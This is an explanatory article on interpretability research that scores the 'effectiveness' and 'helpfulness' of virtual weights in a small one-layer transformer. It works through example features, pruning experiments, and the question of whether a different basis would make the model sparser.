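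$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^2 \cdot 0.001 \cdot 10^{-6} = 2 \times 10^{-9} ,$$

and for the smaller one it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.5^2 \cdot 0.001 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.8 = 2 \times 10^{-5} .$$

The smaller weight is about ten thousand times as effective. Its effect on the loss also has the opposite sign. When the source of the larger weight is active, removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\ln\!\big( 1 - 10^{-6} (1 - e^{-2}) \big) \approx -8.6 \times 10^{-7} .$$

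For the smaller weight, the logarithm is about $-0.082$, and on a fifth of the uses the loss also rises by 0.5. The average change is $0.1 - 0.082 = 0.018$. We then multiply both results by 0.001, because the sources are inactive on all other tokens:

| | Larger weight | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predicted probability of the target | 0.000001 | 0.2 |
| How often the target occurs | never | 20% |
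| Effectiveness (nats) | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Helpfulness (nats) | $-8.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |

These numbers look tiny because each weight is one of 331 million. The model's loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 nats lower than if it gave every token equal probability. If every virtual weight contributed equally to this improvement, each would contribute about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats. The smaller weight contributes about 1,200 times that amount, while the harm from the larger one is about 6% of it.

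### How the two scores are related

For the smaller weight, the two scores are almost the same because its target occurs exactly as often as the model predicts, which makes the average rise in loss equal to the KL divergence that effectiveness estimates. If the target occurred only 10% of the time, the weight's effectiveness would still be $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but its helpfulness would be $-3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

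We can write the relation in general, using the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, which *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives. If $q_j$ is the true probability that token $j$ comes next in a given context, then for small weights

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[ s w\, (q_j - p_j) \big] + \text{effectiveness}(w) .$$

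A positive weight is harmful if the model overestimates the weight's target by enough to outweigh the second term. Effectiveness depends only on the model's predictions, so we can't use it to detect such errors.

The estimate behind effectiveness also becomes unreliable when a weight makes a large difference. For the larger weight, the estimate is nearly twice the exact KL divergence, which is about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$. The error can be much bigger for a weight that suppresses its target, because the formula uses the target's probability after suppression and can therefore underestimate the effect. For example, if a weight of $-5$ reduces a token's probability from 13% to 0.1% whenever its source is active, the exact divergence in those cases is 0.13 nats, but the formula gives 0.012.

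### Weights into features

A weight into a transcoder feature affects the logits only by changing that feature's activation. Let $\Delta f$ be the part of the activation that depends on the weight, and let $v$ be the list of the feature's weights to all the logits. The weight's effect on the logits is then $v\, \Delta f$, and its effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[ (\Delta f)^2\, \text{Var}_p(v) \big] .$$

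The simplest way to find $\Delta f$ would be to use $s w$ when the feature is active and zero when it is not. But this would give no credit to a weight that switches a feature off. Turner and colleagues instead recompute the activation without the weight:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}( f_{\text{pre}} - s w ) ,$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the feature's pre-activation.

For example, a source might always switch off a feature with threshold 3 by lowering its pre-activation from 5 to $-3$. ERA and TWERA are then zero, but the feature's activation would be 5 without the weight, so $\Delta f = -5$ and the inhibition counts.

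The recomputation also corrects the score for positive weights. Suppose a source contributes 10 to a feature whose pre-activation is 6. Removing the weight lowers the pre-activation to $-4$, but the activation only falls from 6 to 0, so $\Delta f$ is 6 instead of 10. Near the threshold, $\Delta f$ can be larger than the contribution. If the pre-activation is 3.5 and the threshold is 3, removing a contribution of 1 switches the feature off and lowers its activation by 3.5.

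Turner and colleagues use the full variance of $v$ because a feature affects many logits at once. They also tried a shortcut that sums $p_j(1 - p_j)\, v_j^2$ over the logits, as if each changed alone, but it correlated less well with helpfulness. For example, if only two tokens are possible, both equally likely, and a feature adds 1 to both logits, the output doesn't change. The full variance is 0, but the shortcut gives 0.5.

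### QK weights

QK weights need a different calculation, because changing the attention to one position also changes the attention to all others. Each score in this model is the sum of four QK weights, since both positions have a token and a position number. Suppose one of these weights adds $\delta$ to the score after the usual division by 8, and the head gives that position a share $A$ of its attention. Removing the weight changes the share to

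$$A' = \frac{A\, e^{-\delta}}{1 - A (1 - e^{-\delta})} .$$

If $A = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the share falls to 0.27, and the other positions' combined share rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

How much this matters depends on what the head would move from each position. Let $v$ now be the effect on the logits if the head attended only to this position, and let $\bar{v}$ be the head's actual effect, which is the average over all positions weighted by attention. Removing the QK weight changes the head's direct contribution to the logits by

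$$- \frac{A (1 - e^{-\delta})}{1 - A (1 - e^{-\delta})}\, (v - \bar{v}) .$$

In the example, the fraction is 0.46. If all positions have the same effect on the logits, then $v = \bar{v}$ and the removal has no direct effect, however much it changes the attention pattern.

The head's output also goes into the transcoder, so Turner and colleagues include the resulting changes in features that are already active. Because they assume that no feature switches on or off, the score can miss inhibition through this route.

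To keep the calculation manageable, the score is computed as if the features were independent, by adding their separate contributions to the variance. If one feature raises a logit and another lowers it by the same amount, the score counts both effects, even though they cancel in the model. It also ignores any cancellation between the features and the head's direct effect on the logits. The formula is not exact when a token occurs several times in a text, because it treats each occurrence separately, while a single QK weight affects several attention scores.

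### What the scores cost

Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens, more than five times the number used to train the model. This required only forward passes, in a single run through the text.

This is possible because the average in the formula for weights into logits, $\mathbb{E}[s^2 p_j(1 - p_j)]$, does not contain $w$. They kept a running total for each pair of source and target and multiplied it by $w^2/2$ at the end. The recomputed activations can't be separated from $w$ in this way, but a weight from an inactive source has no effect, so it doesn't need to be calculated. On any one token, only two of the 5,120 sources of Tokens→Features weights are active, which leaves 8,192 of the 21 million weights in this family to evaluate.

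Measuring helpfulness takes relatively little compute for weights into logits because of the exact formula. About 210 million weights lead to features or attention scores instead, and measuring their helpfulness takes a lot of compute even in a model this small. Turner and colleagues therefore measured it only for the weights in a few detailed examples and for two samples, one of 7,765 weights chosen at random and one of 1,111 weights with extra coverage of the extremes of the effectiveness ranking. They measured both samples over a billion tokens.

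The measurement needs so much text because a weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. When the source of the smaller weight in the example is active, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.42 nats if the target comes next and lowers it by 0.08 if it does not. On average, removal raises the loss by only 0.018 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A 95% confidence interval around that average would exclude zero only after about 470 tokens where the source is active, or 470,000 tokens of text. A weight of 0.05 in the same situation would require about 39 million tokens of text, because the average shrinks with the square of the weight, while the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to the weight.

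Both scores rest on the assumption that removing one weight at a time is informative, but weights can interact when several are removed together, as Arora and colleagues point out. Both also average over a particular text sample, which makes it hard to establish whether a weight helps or hurts when its target is extremely rare. The larger weight in the example would be helpful if its target came next more than once in 2.3 million uses. A billion tokens contain only about a million uses, so the target could be that common and still never come next in the sample.

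The confidence interval would not reveal this. Turner and colleagues use Gaussian intervals, which depend on the variation in the observed data. Removing this weight would have lowered the loss on every observed use, so the interval would lie entirely below zero and the weight would count as harmful, even if a larger sample would have shown it to be slightly helpful.

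## 2026: what the scores showed, and how many weights remain

Turner and colleagues first tried the two scores on the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, which they took from a capitalised paper title in the training text. The word ends with the tokens "IN" and "E", and their small model correctly predicts "E" after "IN".

Three paths contribute to the logits at that point, and each most strongly promotes a different token. For the direct path, which starts from the current token and its position, that token is " Mrs". For attention it is "ely", and for the MLP it is "ATION", which would produce the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" gets the highest total logit because it is the only continuation that all three paths promote fairly strongly.

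The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only raise the loss on the prediction after "IN". As far as Turner and colleagues know, it is the first interference weight that anyone has demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

It is a little less certain that superposition caused the large weight from "IN" to "utions". Turner and colleagues argue that nothing would make this weight large if training adjusted the virtual weights directly. Gradient descent on this weight alone could only lower it, because every use of it makes a wrong token more likely. The weight is probably large because training changed the vectors of "IN" and "utions" to improve other connections. Some of its size could also be left over from the random starting values, since other paths make "utions" so unlikely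 after "IN" that training does little to correct the weight.

For the same reason, its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights. Sorting the list by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top entries and moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top entries were also plausible-sounding upper-case continuations of "IN", and their order largely matched their helpfulness. Discarding every weight below an effectiveness threshold and sorting the rest by size gave a similar result.

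Size is a poor guide here partly because the weights from "IN" are similar in size, with the median about a third of the largest. Their effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, and the median is 1/10,000 of the maximum. But there is no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any threshold is a matter of choice.

### Three features

For some features, the largest weights are the useful ones. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European" and " fran", which also makes sense. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. The feature resembles the Arabic one that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, whose useful weights were separated from the rest.

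Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. Most of the weights near the top are then helpful, but the most harmful weights are still mixed in with them.

Because of the formula for effectiveness, sorting removes erroneous weights to implausible tokens but leaves those to plausible ones. An Arabic character has almost no chance of following a French word ending, so a weight to it barely changes the output. A weight to a plausible token changes the output a lot, even if the model already gives that token too much probability. For example, a French continuation might be right in French text but wrong after a similar ending in Spanish.

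The third feature is for line breaks in code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions, but position input from attention almost cancels the input through these weights. The feature's 50 strongest activations all occur in repeated declarations, such as lists of class members in Java or TypeScript. Turner and colleagues measured the cancellation in 271 contexts. A line fitted to the two inputs had a slope of $-0.993$ and an $r^2$ of 0.912, and their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to switch on.

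Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness brings more informative weights to the top. They include the weight from the line-break token and the negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which explain why the feature is strongly active only on line breaks. When the list is sorted by size, the line-break weight is hard to find among many weak positive ones.

The position weights may also score low because each position occurs on only one token in 1,024, while line breaks are common in code. Since each weight is scored separately, the weights for each position would score low even if position as a whole were important.

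### Size, effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues chose these features as illustrations. They used their sample of 1,111 weights from all six families to see how common the patterns are.

The least effective weights had a helpfulness close to zero. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. When the weights were sorted by size instead, helpful and harmful ones appeared across the whole range, and the largest were helpful in only some families. Weights into features and attention scores were generally less effective and less helpful than weights into logits, but followed the same pattern.

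There is a mathematical reason to expect this, at least for weights into logits. With everything else held fixed, the loss is a convex function of any one such weight, so it has at most one valley. If training could set the weight freely, it would reach the bottom of that valley, and moving the weight to zero could not lower the loss. A harmful weight is therefore one that training has not brought to its best value, either because the weight shares dimensions with others or because training stopped too soon. Errors in the most effective weights tend to raise the loss most, so training pushes hardest to correct them.

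The averages don't distinguish frequent weak effects from rare strong ones, a difference that may matter to someone reading the weights. A weight that adds 0.1 to a logit on one token in a hundred has the same effectiveness as one that adds 1 on one token in ten thousand, if the target is equally likely in both cases. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) draw this distinction for sparse autoencoders in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. Their measure combines the overlap between features with statistics of their activations, and it separates frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones, and constructive interactions from destructive ones. In their experiments, constrained autoencoders mainly reduced the overlap between features that are active together, but still allowed constructive contributions.

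### Removing the least effective weights

If most weights hardly affect the output, we should be able to delete them. Turner and colleagues removed weights from the expanded model in order of increasing effectiveness and measured the loss on held-out text.

Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats. Removing 70% raised it by 0.011 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.070, which the paper's introduction rounds up to 0.1. A rise of 0.070 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first was worse at every density. It was also worse within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

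A model pruned to 15% of its weights still has about 50 million, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original transformer. At 1%, the two have roughly the same number, but the pruned model performs much worse.

Removing weights based on their helpfulness should work better, but Turner and colleagues had not measured it for every weight, so they used their random sample of 7,765 to estimate how many a filter would have to keep. In the sample, 47.6% of weights had a positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% with a negative mean.

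Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all virtual weights would be enough to preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% would preserve 99%. The table gives the number of weights for each share.

| What to preserve | Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Compared with the original's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight with positive mean helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million | 54 times |
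| The loss, to within 0.011 nats | 30% | 99 million | 34 times |
| The loss, to within 0.070 nats | 15% | 50 million | 17 times |
| 99% of the positive helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times |
| 90% of the positive helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 2.8 times |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The first estimate is so high because it counts a weight that barely helps the same as one the model needs. It probably also includes many accidental connections. A very small weight affects the loss nearly in proportion to its value, so reversing its sign turns help into harm, and small weights with random signs would help about half the time. A billion tokens are enough to confirm that some tiny effects are positive, and tens of percent of the weights still counted as helpful when Turner and colleagues required a confidence interval that excludes zero. But passing this test does not show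 that a weight was learned for a purpose.

Imperfect features could raise the count further. Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a feature mixing several meanings can make an interference weight slightly useful.

The amounts of help and harm are better evidence that training shaped the weights. In the sample, the positive values add up to $1.44 \times 10^{-4}$ nats and the negative ones to $1.12 \times 10^{-5}$, about one-thirteenth as much. Scaling these sums to all 331 million weights gives roughly 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. These figures are useful for comparing the estimates, but they cannot be true totals because the whole model is only 4.94 nats better than uniform guessing.

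On this scale, the 99% estimate loses about 0.06 nats of help, close to the damage from pruning by effectiveness to a density of 15%. The 90% estimate loses about 0.6 nats, which is a lot. However, filtering by helpfulness would also remove all the harmful weights, which would offset most of the damage on the same scale. A model with 2.4% of the virtual weights might therefore perform much better than the effectiveness results suggest.

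Nobody has tested this, and the estimate depends on only 189 weights, 2.43% of the sample. It also seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' opinion that a sharper score would not help much. They reason that pruning by effectiveness already brings the model to about the density that the count of helpful weights allows. There may be much more room for improvement if researchers are willing to lose weights that help only slightly, as they often are when they prune circuits.

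Even 8 million weights would be hard to read. Gao and colleagues, and later Drori, trained models to have few nonzero weights, and these models provide some evidence on how many weights people could explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* used a language model to write short programs that predict where in a text each sampled weight matters. The best program for a weight counted as a robust explanation only if its average score on ten further samples of text was reliably high. The paper found robust explanations for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

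Virtual weights are easier to interpret than those raw weights because we know what tokens and logits stand for. But a reader can understand both ends of a connection and still not see why the connection helps.

### Whether the basis is wrong

Turner and colleagues suspect that the model stays dense because they describe it in the wrong basis, or set of units. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another.

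One example is that tokens that end words lead to tokens that begin new ones. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens of the first kind and 1,500 of the second. Connecting each ending to each beginning takes 1.5 million virtual weights, all of which may be helpful. With one extra unit for "a word has just ended", the same rule takes 1,000 connections into that unit and 1,500 out of it. No score for single weights can reveal this simpler form, because each of the 1.5 million weights is worth keeping.

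Positions are probably another case. About a quarter of the virtual weights have a position at one or both ends. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so their weights should be similar too, and a few units such as "near the start of the text" might replace hundreds of positions.

These examples make the explanation plausible, but the measurements don't rule out others. Another possible cause is the transcoder, which Turner and colleagues say could be improved. About 37% of the virtual weights begin or end at one of its features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, in which case they would share those neurons' mixed meanings. One of its case studies, on Google's Gemma 3 4B, is more encouraging. One neuron responded to "red" and "transparent", and another to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "red",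 while several transcoder features had only "red" among their strongest activations. Only one of those features closely matched a single neuron.

The attention heads could matter more, because 82% of the virtual weights pass through a head. If a head does several unrelated jobs, its weights for all of them appear in the same matrices. Splitting the heads would separate the jobs but also multiply the weights. If each head became ten units, the 273 million weights through heads would become 2.7 billion, and the share worth keeping would have to fall to a tenth of its current value to leave the same number to read.

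A better transcoder or better heads would not change the 21 million weights that lead directly from tokens and positions to logits. Many of these weights probably have to be nonzero as long as tokens are the units, since thousands of tokens can follow a common word, each with a slightly different probability.

Scores for single weights may also be misleading when many weights are removed together. The pruning results offer slight evidence of this. Raising the pruned share from 70% to 85% removed another 50 million weights, each with an effectiveness of at most $8.0 \times 10^{-10}$ nats. Their scores add up to at most 0.040 nats, but the loss rose by 0.060. Effectiveness estimates the change in the output rather than in the loss, which may explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from weights that do similar work, so that the loss rises little when one is removed but a lot when all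 of them are.

Joint effects could also make the model look denser than it is, since two weights that only cancel each other both count as helpful. Turner and colleagues did not retrain the remaining weights. Researchers can remove about 90% of a vision model's parameters without losing accuracy if they retrain it after pruning. Retraining the virtual weights might allow a much sparser model here too, but the result would no longer describe the original transformer.

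The wrong basis is probably part of the reason so many weights remain, but nobody knows how large a part. This idea is hard to refute, because a dense result in one basis doesn't rule out a sparse one in another. Turner and colleagues suggest using their scores to recognise a better basis, in which the vast majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful. The test must also require that the basis directions be interpretable, because sparsity alone is easy to achieve. For example, a singular value decomposition turns all the direct weights from tokens to logits into at most 256 separate connections, but the directions they connect mean nothing to a reader.

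*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to find better units. The method changes coordinates to drop directions that have no effect on later layers and minimise the interactions between the rest. It worked on small networks for modular addition and image recognition. In GPT-2 Small and a small model trained on children's stories, however, the interactions remained relatively dense and the features were no more interpretable than before. This is only weak evidence against Turner and colleagues' hope, because a change of coordinates gives no more features than there are dimensions and so cannot separate features in superposition.

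### From one layer to large models

The "utions" weight shows that a large virtual weight in a trained language model can be purely harmful on its training data. The evidence is stronger because the model has no normalisation, so the weight adds exactly the same amount every time "IN" occurs. In a model with normalisation, one would first have to show that the apparent harm did not come from the approximation.

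But a model with one MLP has no virtual weights from one transcoder feature to another, so none of the six families contains the connections that Ameisen and colleagues found hard to read in March 2025. In a deeper network, later layers might correct some of the interference from earlier layers, or they might pass it on and add to it. We can't tell from these results which happens more.

The percentages may not hold for other models either. The small model saw only about 34 training tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights. Size matters too. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a larger model can learn part of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training. They study interference between tasks rather than between weights, but their argument is a reason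 not to treat a tiny model as a scaled-down copy of a large one.

Turner and colleagues think their scores may be useful for weights into logits in other models. For the other families of weights, they say the scores scale poorly to frontier models and recommend developing substitutes that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. On about 27,000 weights, effectiveness was quite similar to a version of ERA. Because that version recomputed the activations of target features, the similarity doesn't resolve the original ERA's problem with inhibition.

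There is preliminary evidence that connections contain useful information in other settings. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether artificially strengthening the feature (steering) will change the model's behaviour.

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the measurements in the small language model, or a direct reply to them. The closest work is the learned ranking that Arora and colleagues tested on a copy of the 2025 toy model. Applying their method to Turner and colleagues' model would require learning 331 million scores, which would fit in about 1.3 gigabytes of memory. This would directly test whether the model can work with only 2% of its virtual weights.
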